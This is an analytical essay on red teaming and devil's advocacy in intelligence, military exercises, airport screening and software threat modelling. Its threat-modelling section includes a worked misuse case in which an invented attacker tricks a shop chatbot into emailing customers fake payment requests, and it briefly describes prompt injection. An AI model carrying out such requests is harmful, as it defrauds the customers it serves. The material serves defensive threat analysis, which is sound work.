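For more than sixty years, intelligence agencies and armed forces have asked people to predict what real adversaries would do, and in several cases the adversary's later behaviour is now public. These predictions were harder than the ones in Green's experiments, because nobody gave the players a list of possible outcomes. However, most of the groups in the famous cases didn't play an adversary. Some argued against their own side's analysts, and others smuggled fake bombs past airport guards.

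### The Vietnam war games

In April and September 1964, the Joint Chiefs of Staff held two war games, Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64, about what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. One team of officers and civilian officials made decisions for the United States, and another made them for North Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, took part in the second game.

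Many people in Washington hoped that steadily heavier bombing would persuade the North's leaders to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The people playing those leaders responded by sending more men south, and the American team had to choose between a larger war and a retreat. The report on the second game concluded that bombing would not quickly end the insurgency and might barely affect living standards in the North, which were already low.

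The sustained bombing campaign began in March 1965 and lasted until the autumn of 1968. North Vietnam sent more troops south, as the players had done in the games, and the United States eventually had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam. Johnson and his advisers had gone ahead despite the games because they feared that South Vietnam would collapse if they did nothing, and the games hadn't produced an attractive alternative.

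Of the famous cases, this one comes closest to simulated interaction, because each side had to respond to the other's moves. But a State Department study in early 1964 had also concluded that bombing the North was unlikely to work, without anyone playing Hanoi. CIA analysts were just as pessimistic in a 1966 study of the Vietnamese communists' will to persist, which they wrote partly from the enemy's point of view. The games were right, but other methods gave the same answer, so it's hard to say what the role-play added.

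### Team B

In 1975 a board of outsiders who advised the president on intelligence asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three teams reviewed the same evidence as the CIA's own analysts. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked quietly and got on well with the analysts. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B.

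Nobody on Pipes's Team B played the Soviet leadership, but the team's main complaint was that the CIA was mirroring, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It said the agency's analysts expected Soviet leaders to be content, as Americans were, with deterring a nuclear war. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and were preparing to fight and win such a war.

Some of its claims were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. It also considered whether the Soviet navy could detect submarines without listening for them. It found no evidence of such a system but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, an argument that no evidence could count against.

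In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year of Team B's report. After the Cold War, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Pipes had a point about mirroring, since Soviet military doctrine did discuss how to fight a nuclear war. But his team replaced one mistaken picture of the adversary with another that was probably worse. Eyal, Steffel and Epley's experiments also point to this risk.

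Team B's conclusions soon leaked, and opponents of détente used them to argue for more military spending. Several members of the team later joined the Reagan administration, which greatly increased that spending, though it might well have done so anyway. In 2005, an official commission on American intelligence recommended more contrarian analysis, but warned against repeating Team B's mistake of challenging the accepted view only from the more hawkish side.

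### Aircraft as weapons

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are probably the most common argument for red teams. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the official inquiry's report, found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, from the enemy's perspective or any other. The Commission believed that a red team analysis would soon have revealed al-Qaeda's main difficulty, finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die doing it.

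The Commission also explained that this would have helped because analysts who knew what the plotters lacked could have listed signs that someone was trying to get it, such as suspicious people training on large jets or shopping for advanced flight simulators. They could then have asked other agencies to report those signs. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists taking an interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of central intelligence heard about the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on warnings because nobody had been looking for such signs.

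This is a clear account of how an attacker's viewpoint could help a defender. But it describes an analysis that nobody carried out, and the commissioners wrote it knowing how the plot had ended. They were aware of this problem and opened the chapter with a warning about hindsight.

Their own evidence also gives some reason for doubt, because several people in government had already imagined something similar. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. A Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative, studied the legal problems of shooting down an aircraft in such a plot. The military planners of an air defence exercise considered including a hijacked airliner that crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from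 the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

In an August 1999 paper, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated aviation security, listed a suicide hijacking among bin Laden's options but judged it unlikely. They thought he wanted to free prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh". A hijacker who kills himself and his hostages can't exchange them for prisoners, so the analysts considered suicide a last resort.

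Their conclusion follows from the goal they assumed he had, but that assumption was wrong. The mistake was reasonable at the time, because in December 1998 the CIA had told President Clinton that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free prisoners. A red team at the Counterterrorist Center would have read the same reports and might have made the same mistake. It could have reached the Commission's answer by asking how to kill as many people as possible with an airliner, but it would have needed a reason to ask that question.

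A red team would also have had to choose this question from among many. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, when the government was receiving tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists. To find the flight schools, it would have had to work through the requirements of many plots, most of which nobody would ever attempt.

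The CIA set up its Red Cell within days of the September 11 attacks. In an interview in WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, a novelist who has written about the unit gives the date as 13 September and says that George Tenet, the agency's director, wanted its loose cannons and wild thinkers in one room. He also thinks that an analyst who had predicted the attacks the day before they happened would have been laughed out of headquarters. The 9/11 Commission's examples suggest instead that colleagues would have accepted that the idea was possible and gone back to work.

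The CIA's Red Cell writes short memos meant to provoke thought, and they don't represent the agency's official view. Most are secret. Two that the CIA has released, from March 2003, discuss what might happen if Saddam Hussein went into exile, which he never did. *Red Team*, a set of teaching materials from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives students another memo as a model. That memo, dated 11 March 2010, warns that public apathy might not be enough to keep West European governments in the Afghan war.

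Dutch combat troops left Afghanistan that August, but the Dutch government had already fallen in February over whether they should stay. French combat troops left at the end of 2012, two years before NATO's combat mission ended, and German troops stayed until 2021. A scorer could call the memo right about France, late about the Netherlands and wrong about Germany, or could decide that "might not be enough" was not a prediction. There appears to be no public tally of the Red Cell's successes and failures, and it would be difficult to make one for memos like these.

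### Before the Iraq war

In the autumn of 2001, Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, set up another small unit, the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group. Its first two members reread existing intelligence for links between terrorist groups and states that might support them. Feith's office thought the agencies had missed such links because they assumed that a secular ruler like Saddam Hussein wouldn't work with religious militants. Like Team B, the group challenged the accepted view of the adversary without having anyone play the adversary's role.

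By September 2002, this work had grown into a briefing for White House officials, which described Iraq and al-Qaeda as having a "mature, symbiotic relationship". It cited a supposed meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA doubted that the meeting had happened, and later inquiries found no evidence of it, or of Iraq and al-Qaeda working together on attacks. Tenet had no chance to answer a slide about flaws in the agencies' methods, because it was in the White House version of the briefing but not in his.

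In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found the office's work legal but inappropriate, partly because its briefings didn't make clear how much they differed from the agencies' consensus. Senior officials had already used the alleged connection to argue for war. They had other reasons for wanting war, so the group's influence is uncertain, but its mistake supported the view its superiors already favoured. A contrarian unit can disagree with analysts and still tell decision-makers what they want to hear.

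Millennium Challenge 2002 was a military exercise with a real opponent, at least at first. The US Joint Forces Command held it in July and August 2002, with about 13,500 participants and a budget of about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them. When they issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a large salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the computer simulation, he sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

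The organisers restored the fleet and carried on, which was defensible because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings and had limited time. But they then told Van Riper's side to leave some of its air defences exposed and not to fire on certain aircraft carrying troops. He stepped aside in protest. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own report on the exercise that the organisers ended up constraining the opposing force so heavily that they had scripted an American victory.

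Van Riper's attack was a single run of a simulation, and the war in Iraq the following year didn't test it, because Iraq had no comparable force of boats and missiles. Even so, it is often described as a prophecy that the Pentagon suppressed. The exercise does show that a good role-player can interfere with the organisers' plans. Van Riper's win on the second day disrupted their schedule and their trial of new concepts.

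### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel's military intelligence directorate created its devil's advocate unit after failing to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. The unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is a Talmudic phrase for the opposite view. The unit has existed for half a century, making it one of the longest trials of dissent within an institution.

*Intelligence Supervision*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, reviews a book about the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. They describe four ways to challenge an assessment: argue the opposite as a devil's advocate, shadow the analysts, develop an alternative, or review the work as a peer. The first difficulty is often finding a claim to challenge, because analysts tend to write vaguely or mix several arguments together.

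The unit is meant to shock and unsettle its colleagues, which damages its relations with them. Analysts may stop involving it in everyday discussions, so it learns too late what they are thinking. They can also complain, sometimes with good reason, that the unit has missed details that specialists know. The book recommends more dialogue and less confrontation, and finds that the unit is more effective when the head of intelligence trusts the unit's leader.

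In September 2023, most Israeli officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, the head of the unit disputed this view four times in one week. He sent out written notes on 21 and 26 September, which he said went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He also argued his case in a speech at an annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

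He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its strategic position was worsening. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. He reasoned from the adversary's interests, as role thinking requires, and reached a conclusion most of his colleagues rejected.

On 7 October, ten days after his last warning, Hamas and its allies broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. The warnings had not changed the prevailing assessment or led the army to prepare for an invasion.

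The case is impressive, but the Times of Israel's account of it rests on a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, about two months after the attack. His memory may be accurate, but people's memories of their own predictions are unreliable, as Fischhoff and Beyth found, and he had strong reasons to remember having warned of the attack because his unit existed to prevent such a surprise. The army could settle the question by publishing the notes of 21 and 26 September in full.

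Even by his own account, he predicted only a "confrontation", which could also mean a few days of rocket fire, and he gave no date, place or method. Israel had fought three short rounds in Gaza between May 2021 and May 2023, roughly one every ten months. If they had come at random at that rate, the chance of another starting within any three months would have been about 26%. Hamas had stayed out of the last two, though, so predicting that Hamas itself would start one was bolder than predicting an event with a 26% chance.

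Other people had warned of something closer to what happened. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas invasion plan, known as Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in a signals intelligence unit reported that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, and she repeated the warning over the following months. Soldiers watching the border also reported suspicious activity. In September 2026 the army dismissed a Gaza Division intelligence officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary", as Swan reported in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (2026).

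The devil's advocate inferred from Hamas's interests that it might attack, while the signals officer read its plan and watched it rehearse. She came nearer to what Eyal, Steffel and Epley call perspective getting, and her warning was much more specific, but neither warning was enough. There were also signs that only intelligence collection could have found. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) lists newly released examples from the eve of the attack, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards, movements by rocket and anti-tank units, and the arrival of Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, in an emergency shelter.

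IsraelInfo's *Хроника проигнорированных предупреждений*, a Russian-language summary of an Israeli press investigation, reports that military and intelligence chiefs also sent the prime minister dozens of direct warnings in the months before the attack. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology, and sees the same patterns in the failure of 1973. Israel had created the devil's advocate unit largely to prevent such groupthink.

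Acting on the unit's warning would have meant keeping extra troops deployed with no indication of when they could go home. According to some reports, Hamas had planned to attack at Passover that spring but called it off after noticing changes in the Israeli army's deployment. The army then treated its precautions as a response to a false alarm. If the reports are right, a successful warning made people less willing to believe the next one.

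The unit's forecasting can't be judged without a count of how many of its other warnings proved wrong, and no such count is public. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *devils advocacy and cyber security* credits the unit's contrary opinions with an impact in several instances, but successes alone don't give a rate. The INSS book gives no success rate and argues that one would be the wrong measure, because the unit succeeds by making analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not its own assessment turns out to be true.

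That is a reasonable aim for a critic, but it makes the events of September 2023 hard to interpret. The unit's record would be remarkable if it had warned about Gaza only twice in a decade, but if it had warned every month for years, a warning in the month before the attack was inevitable. Public information is consistent with both.

### Testing the checkpoint

Airport security has much better data, because testers can find out at once whether they succeeded. FAA agents have carried dangerous objects through American checkpoints to test the screeners since the 1970s. The screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. These tests were fairly easy, and screeners generally did worse when testers behaved more like real attackers.

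In the 1990s the FAA also had a covert red team. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, later told the 9/11 Commission that the team had got past airport security about 90% of the time and that its superiors had done little in response. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, concluded in 2003 that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public.

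The team showed that screeners would miss bombs and guns. The September 11 hijackers mostly relied on short knives, which the rules then allowed on board if the blade was under four inches, and on crews trained to cooperate with hijackers. They could have passed through a checkpoint that worked perfectly, so the team's results were not a missed warning of the attacks.

Later tests produced similar figures. In 2015, news leaked that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled fake explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. If those attempts were a fair sample, the true failure rate was probably between 88% and 99%. The department replaced the acting head of the screening agency and ordered retraining. In 2017, reports of another round put the failure rate at around 80%.

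The failure rate in these tests gives the chance that an attempt gets past the guards, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. Despite these failure rates, nobody brought down an airliner between 2001 and 2017 with a bomb carried through an American checkpoint. A defence that fails 95% of the time can go years without a breach if almost nobody attacks it. If ten thousand people try, even a defence that fails 1% of the time will let about a hundred through.

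An attack success rate for a language model has the same limitation. But covert testers don't need a theory of the adversary's motives, and one who gets a fake bomb onto an aircraft has found a real weakness even if no terrorist ever thinks of exploiting it. The findings of covert tests are therefore more reliable than those of the red cells, though narrower in scope.

### Sorting the cases

In the table, a warning is "heeded" if decision-makers did broadly what it implied they should, and "ignored" if they did not, even if they had read it carefully. For the airport tests, "right" means right about the defence.

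| | Heeded | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Airport tests of 2015, in part | Vietnam war games; Israel's devil's advocate in September 2023; FAA red team before 2001 |
| Wrong | Team B on Soviet objectives; the Pentagon's counterterrorism evaluation group | No famous case |

Three cases can't be counted as successes or failures. The Counterterrorist Center never did the analysis that the 9/11 Commission wished for, Van Riper's attack was never tested against real events, and the CIA Red Cell's known memos are too tentative or too few to score.

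Two of these placements are debatable. The Israeli warning correctly predicted a confrontation but gave no hint of an invasion. Before Team B wrote anything, it already had allies who wanted a military build-up, so "heeded" may overstate its influence. Moving either case would make little difference, because the table's main problem is what it leaves out.

Warnings that were wrong and ignored are missing from the record because nobody has a reason to write about them. If a devil's advocate warns that a neighbour is about to attack, but the generals disagree and no attack comes, the memo is filed away. This must have happened many times at a unit that has existed for fifty years. Warnings that were right and heeded are also hard to find, because if the army reinforces a border and the enemy is deterred, there is no attack to show that the warning was right.

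Other warnings become known after a disaster, when journalists and official inquiries search for anyone who predicted it and usually find someone. Suppose a government's red cells write 200 dissenting assessments, of which 10 turn out to be right. Historians learn about six of the correct ones, because disasters followed, and two of the wrong ones, because they helped to start an arms race or a war. The red cells were right in 75% of the cases historians know about, but in only 5% of all cases.

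A success rate would also need to be compared with that of ordinary analysts, who may be better than their famous failures suggest. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and they tended to be less confident than their record justified. Nobody seems to have scored a devil's advocate unit this way, although the Canadian study shows it could be done.

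The better the ordinary analysts are, the more often a devil's advocate will be wrong. If analysts are right nine times out of ten, a unit that opposes every accepted assessment will be wrong nine times out of ten. When American officials considered appointing a devil's advocate in 1974 and 1975, several saw this problem. George Carver, who oversaw the national intelligence officers, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are. Another official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct.

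How much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely it is before an attack than at other times. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 2%, and an analyst issues a warning in half of the months before attacks but only 5% of other months. Her warning is ten times as likely when an attack is coming, so it raises the odds of one from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17%. That may well justify cancelling leave and reinforcing a border. If a devil's advocate warns just as often in quiet months as in dangerous ones, the probability stays at 2%, however good the argument sounds.

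The head of the Israeli unit may have been sincere in September 2023, but his readers knew his job was to disagree, and they would have had trouble telling a real alarm from a routine exercise.

### Experiments on dissent

Experimenters can compare groups with and without a devil's advocate, and they keep the failures in the data. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group approaches for improving strategic decision making*, had groups of MBA students work on a business case. Judges rated the recommendations of groups with a devil's advocate higher than those of groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again. Israel's unit has likewise had strained relations with its colleagues for decades.

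Assigned dissent has a weaker effect than sincere dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the view assigned to him. Sincere dissenters led their groups to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

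It isn't clear why a sincere dissenter should do better even than a devil's advocate who holds the same view. Perhaps people treat an assigned argument as a game to win, but wonder whether a view is true when a colleague risks unpopularity for it. One of the American officials in 1974 worried instead that a devil's advocate would take more and more extreme positions because everyone knew it was a role.

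Sincere dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member received different information, arranged so that the best candidate looked unimpressive until the group combined it. Groups whose members all started out favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that disagreed at first chose the best one more often, even when every member's initial choice was wrong, and did better still when one member had initially favoured the best candidate. Disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the problem more thoroughly.

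This somewhat supports the Israeli authors' claim that a critic can be useful without being correct. But the groups in the experiment already had all the information they needed and only had to share it. In September 2023 the signals officer's reports existed, so a more thorough discussion might have brought them to the right people. Before September 2001, nobody in the American government knew the plot, so discussion would not have revealed it, though it might have connected Moussaoui with the report from Arizona.

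An organisation can't appoint a sincere dissenter, because the appointment makes the dissent look insincere, but it can look for people who already disagree and make sure they are heard. Israel's military intelligence had a procedure meant to get dissenting assessments to senior officers whatever the author's rank, but it evidently failed to get the signals officer's warnings taken seriously. The laboratory studies don't show how to fix this, because their groups consisted of equals who talked for an hour or so, and nobody's career depended on the outcome.

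Devil's advocacy is one of several dozen structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to protect analysts from bias. American law has required intelligence agencies to do alternative analysis since 2004, but many of the techniques have had little or no testing. Devil's advocacy and brainstorming have some experimental support, though people usually produce more ideas by brainstorming alone and pooling the results than by brainstorming aloud in a group. The evidence is worse for the analysis of competing hypotheses, a well-known technique in which analysts list possible explanations in a table and check each piece of evidence against all of them.

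In *The 'Analysis of Competing Hypotheses' in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this technique, which had been part of analysts' training for years. They randomly assigned some of 50 working intelligence analysts to use it, and those who did skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

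The CIA's handbook of these techniques also includes red team analysis, in which analysts put themselves in the adversary's circumstances and write as the adversary would, sometimes in the first person. The experiments on dissent show that disagreement can improve a group's decisions, but they don't test red team analysis, and they measure the quality of plans and choices far more often than the accuracy of predictions about an opponent. The closest evidence on writing as the adversary is still Green and Armstrong's work on role thinking, which is discouraging.

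## Does an attacker's viewpoint find more threats than a checklist?

Software security allows a fairer test than intelligence work because researchers can give many teams the same system, assign each team a method and count everything the team writes down, including mistakes. In threat modelling, a team follows a structured procedure to list ways someone could attack a system, ideally before its release.

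### One component, two methods

A furniture shop might have a chatbot that answers customers and can email them from the shop's own address. The standard checklist for such a system is STRIDE, named for the initials of its six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented it in 1999, and Microsoft adopted it in 2002, according to *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018).

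The analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system. It has four kinds of element: outside parties such as customers, processes that do something with data, stores that keep it, and the flows between them. A chart then shows which of the six threats to consider for each kind. For an outside party, these are only spoofing and repudiation, but for a process, such as the part of the chatbot that writes and sends email, they are all six.

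| Category | Meaning | Example for the email component |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger poses as a customer and has her order details sent to him |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone alters a message between the chatbot and the mail server |
| Repudiation | Denying an action, honestly or not | A customer denies having cancelled an order, and the shop has no log to check |
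| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone who has no right to it | The chatbot puts one customer's address in an email to another |
| Denial of service | Using up what the system needs to run | Someone submits thousands of long requests until the email quota runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something reserved for others | A customer gets the chatbot to send the accounts department a refund order that only managers may issue |

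For each category, the analyst then works through a "threat tree", which divides the category into more specific attacks, and discards those that can't happen in this system. Finally, the analyst writes up the remaining threats, often as misuse cases, which describe step by step how someone would abuse the system.

A persona non grata is an invented attacker with stated motives, goals and skills, from whom the analyst derives misuse cases. The four steps in *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) could produce the following attacker for the furniture shop.

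1. **Motives.** Dana answered the shop's phones until the chatbot replaced her. She needs money and resents the company.
2. **Goals.** She wants customers to pay her for furniture they have ordered from the shop, without becoming suspicious enough to ring and check.
3. **Skills.** She can't program, but she knows how the shop words its payment reminders and remembers some customers who always order by email. She has the use of a bank account in another name.
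4. **Misuse cases.** Dana starts a chat, gives a customer's email address as her own and asks for a written summary of "what we agreed", including a balance due and an account number. The customer receives a payment request from the shop's real address. If the chatbot won't include bank details, Dana asks it to include a phone number and waits for the customer to call.

An analyst using STRIDE could easily miss this. When considering spoofing, she would probably ask whether a stranger could pose as a customer to read that customer's data, but Dana poses as one to send that customer a message. Nothing in the system breaks, and the chatbot sends a summary as the shop intended.

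However, thinking about Dana wouldn't lead anyone to the missing log or the exhausted email quota. She has nothing to gain from disabling the chatbot, and she doesn't know how to alter a message on its way to the mail server. A second persona, such as a bored teenager, might help people find the quota problem. The missing log is harder to find with personas, because a customer who denies cancelling an order may have forgotten doing it, and nobody would invent her as an attacker.

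Both methods can also miss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. An analyst could list it under tampering or elevation of privilege, but wouldn't learn from either heading that such an attack is possible. Dana would use it only if the person who invented her had heard of it.

Mead's own example has a similar limitation. Her persona, Mike, is a contractor who is turned down for a job with a local authority. He steals radio equipment, sets up a fake control station, disables the alarms and makes the pumps release raw sewage. Mike is based on Vitek Boden, who did much the same in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. The example illustrates the format well, but Mead already knew about the attack, so it isn't evidence that a persona would have predicted it.

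### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest comparison of these methods in 2015 and 2016, with more than 250 participants, from beginners to working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system.

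The third method in the study was Security Cards, a deck of 42 cards from the University of Washington. Nine cards deal with the harm an attack could do to people, 13 with the adversary's motives, 11 with the adversary's resources and nine with methods of attack. A team sorts the cards by how relevant and risky each seems for the system, and uses them to brainstorm.

The researchers counted how many threat types from a list drawn up by professionals each team found. They reported results for 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using personas. The persona teams were the most consistent, so a threat that one team found was one the others were likely to find too, but they covered a narrow set of threats. The Security Cards teams together found the most types, though individual teams varied a lot and many of their items weren't on the professionals' list. The STRIDE teams also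 varied greatly. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

Teams using the STRIDE checklist produced less uniform results than teams that invented attackers. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* says that the STRIDE teams' findings seemed to depend more on their members' background and experience. This makes sense because the checklist gives every team the same word, "tampering", but each team has to think of ways to tamper.

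A follow-up study suggests why the persona teams were so alike. People may find it easier to invent different attackers than different attacks. In the study, 108 students worked in small teams and invented attackers for a drone system. Those for the lead drone of a swarm included an angry engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, a famous hacker who wanted recognition and an angry activist. The characters varied, but nearly all of their attacks involved taking control of the drone, crashing it or cutting off its communications.

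Security Cards is in effect a checklist of attackers, with 33 of its 42 cards about the adversary, so this study should not be treated as a contest between the attacker's viewpoint and the checklist. The two methods that focus on attackers gave almost opposite results. Those from personas were narrow and consistent, while those from Security Cards were broad and erratic. The most likely reason is that the cards make a team consider a dozen kinds of motive, including religion, diplomacy and self-promotion, while a persona team can stop at the first few attackers that come to mind.

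The number of teams also matters, as the number of sessions does in role-play. If each team has a 5% chance of finding a rare type of threat, whatever its method, the chance that at least one team finds it is 69% with 23 teams, 58% with 17 and 49% with 13. Some of the breadth of Security Cards may therefore come from having ten more teams than STRIDE. A company would usually have only one team, so the average per team matters more to it than the combined total.

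The professionals' list is a questionable standard because it records what experts thought of, not what attackers later did. Mead acknowledges that items outside it may be "false positives or just unusual". A team that thought of a trick like Dana's would have got no credit for it if the professionals had missed it, although finding such tricks is a large part of why organisations hire red teams. The study can therefore show which method makes beginners think more like professionals, but not which one anticipates attacks.

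In *Threat Modeling*, a companion report from the same institute, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) examined 12 methods and found no comprehensive study comparing them all. They wrote that they could only speculate about how effective the methods were. By then, the institute had begun to combine personas, cards and parts of STRIDE into a hybrid method.

### How much of the checklist do people get through?

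In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested how well STRIDE keeps people from skipping the dull parts. They studied 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. Two security experts then marked their reports.

The teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including the time they spent writing them up. On average, 81% of the threats they listed were valid. But they found only 36% of the threats they should have found.

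To calculate this 36%, the experts decided which entries in STRIDE's threat trees applied to the newspaper system. The students missed almost two-thirds of those entries, even though they had the same trees to consult. Threats outside the trees didn't count, so the students' recall of real attacks could have been higher or lower.

The experts found no particular threats that the students tended to forget. They thought the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams, since the tree for denial of service alone has 20 end points. Checking every element of a team's diagram against every relevant entry would have produced 214 threats on average. Spending more time didn't reliably help. One team found 53 of its 55 threats but also had the most false alarms. Another found eight of 60. Without the best team, the average share of threats found falls from 36% to 29%.

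In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and the results were slightly worse. They found 31% of the relevant threats, and 76% of the threats they listed were valid.

STRIDE may still have made the students more careful. Before using it, the third-year teams had to specify how the system would check users' identities, but all of them assumed that some check existed. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expired and ways for customers to tell the real service from a scam. But there was no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from spending longer on the system.

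Later experiments compared two ways of applying STRIDE, going through the diagram one element at a time or one interaction at a time. In the original study, with 110 students, 62% of the threats listed by element and 58% of those listed by interaction were valid. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, and the figures were 40% and 43%. The two variants did not differ significantly in either study, whether measured by the share of listed threats that were valid or by the number of valid threats per hour.

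Results varied far more among the students than between the variants. In the replication, teams of two or three found between zero and ten valid threats in about two hours. The marking was strict: a threat without a description counted as wrong even if it was real, and one team had 63 items marked wrong. So the fall in precision from 81% in the newspaper study to about 40% here may not mean that these students had worse ideas.

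### Reviewers with a role

None of the STRIDE studies randomly assigned people to a role or a checklist. Researchers in a related field, software inspection, have done this many times. In an inspection, reviewers read a document such as a specification and look for faults before programmers rely on it. Reviewers with a checklist look for common kinds of fault. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document, such as a customer, a designer or a tester. The tester might draft tests from the specification and note where it is too vague to test.

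These roles are all friendly, so the experiments can show whether a role helps but not whether a hostile one does. Many of the experiments favour roles. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which 50 students found more errors with perspectives than with checklists. It also lists a 1996 experiment by Basili and colleagues in which professional developers found more faults with perspectives than with other techniques. Two replications supported the 1996 result. In three linked studies at Bosch Telecom, with 60 professional developers in total, teams using perspectives found more distinct faults in code than teams using checklists, and at a lower cost per fault.

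Other results are less favourable. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which students looked for faults in design diagrams. Students with a role found 69% of the faults, and those with a checklist found 70%. The students with roles finished sooner, but the checklist had a lower cost per fault.

This near-tie appears to come from a group led by Giedre Sabaliauskaite. The 2017 paper lists the group's work among experiments with similarly favourable findings, though it may be citing a different experiment. Even so, the example shows how easily a list of studies can make the evidence look more uniform than it is. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) makes the related criticism that narrative summaries make it hard to tell objectively whether a technique has an effect and how large it is.

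The Shape of Code's *The empirical investigation of perspective based reading data analysis* (2015) also describes a problem with the 1996 experiment's design. On the first day, the developers used their normal technique to review a NASA specification and a more ordinary one, for a cash machine or a parking garage. On the second day, they learned perspective-based reading and reviewed two more. The two groups read the documents in opposite orders, so an easy document couldn't explain the result. But everyone used perspective-based reading second, because people can't unlearn a technique, so some of the improvement may have come from a day's practice at finding faults.

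A checklist may also be a weak baseline. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) reports no significant difference in faults found, effort or false alarms between reviewers who used a checklist and reviewers who read however they liked. It cites two earlier experiments on specifications with the same result. Some of the advantage of roles over checklists could therefore be an advantage over having no real method.

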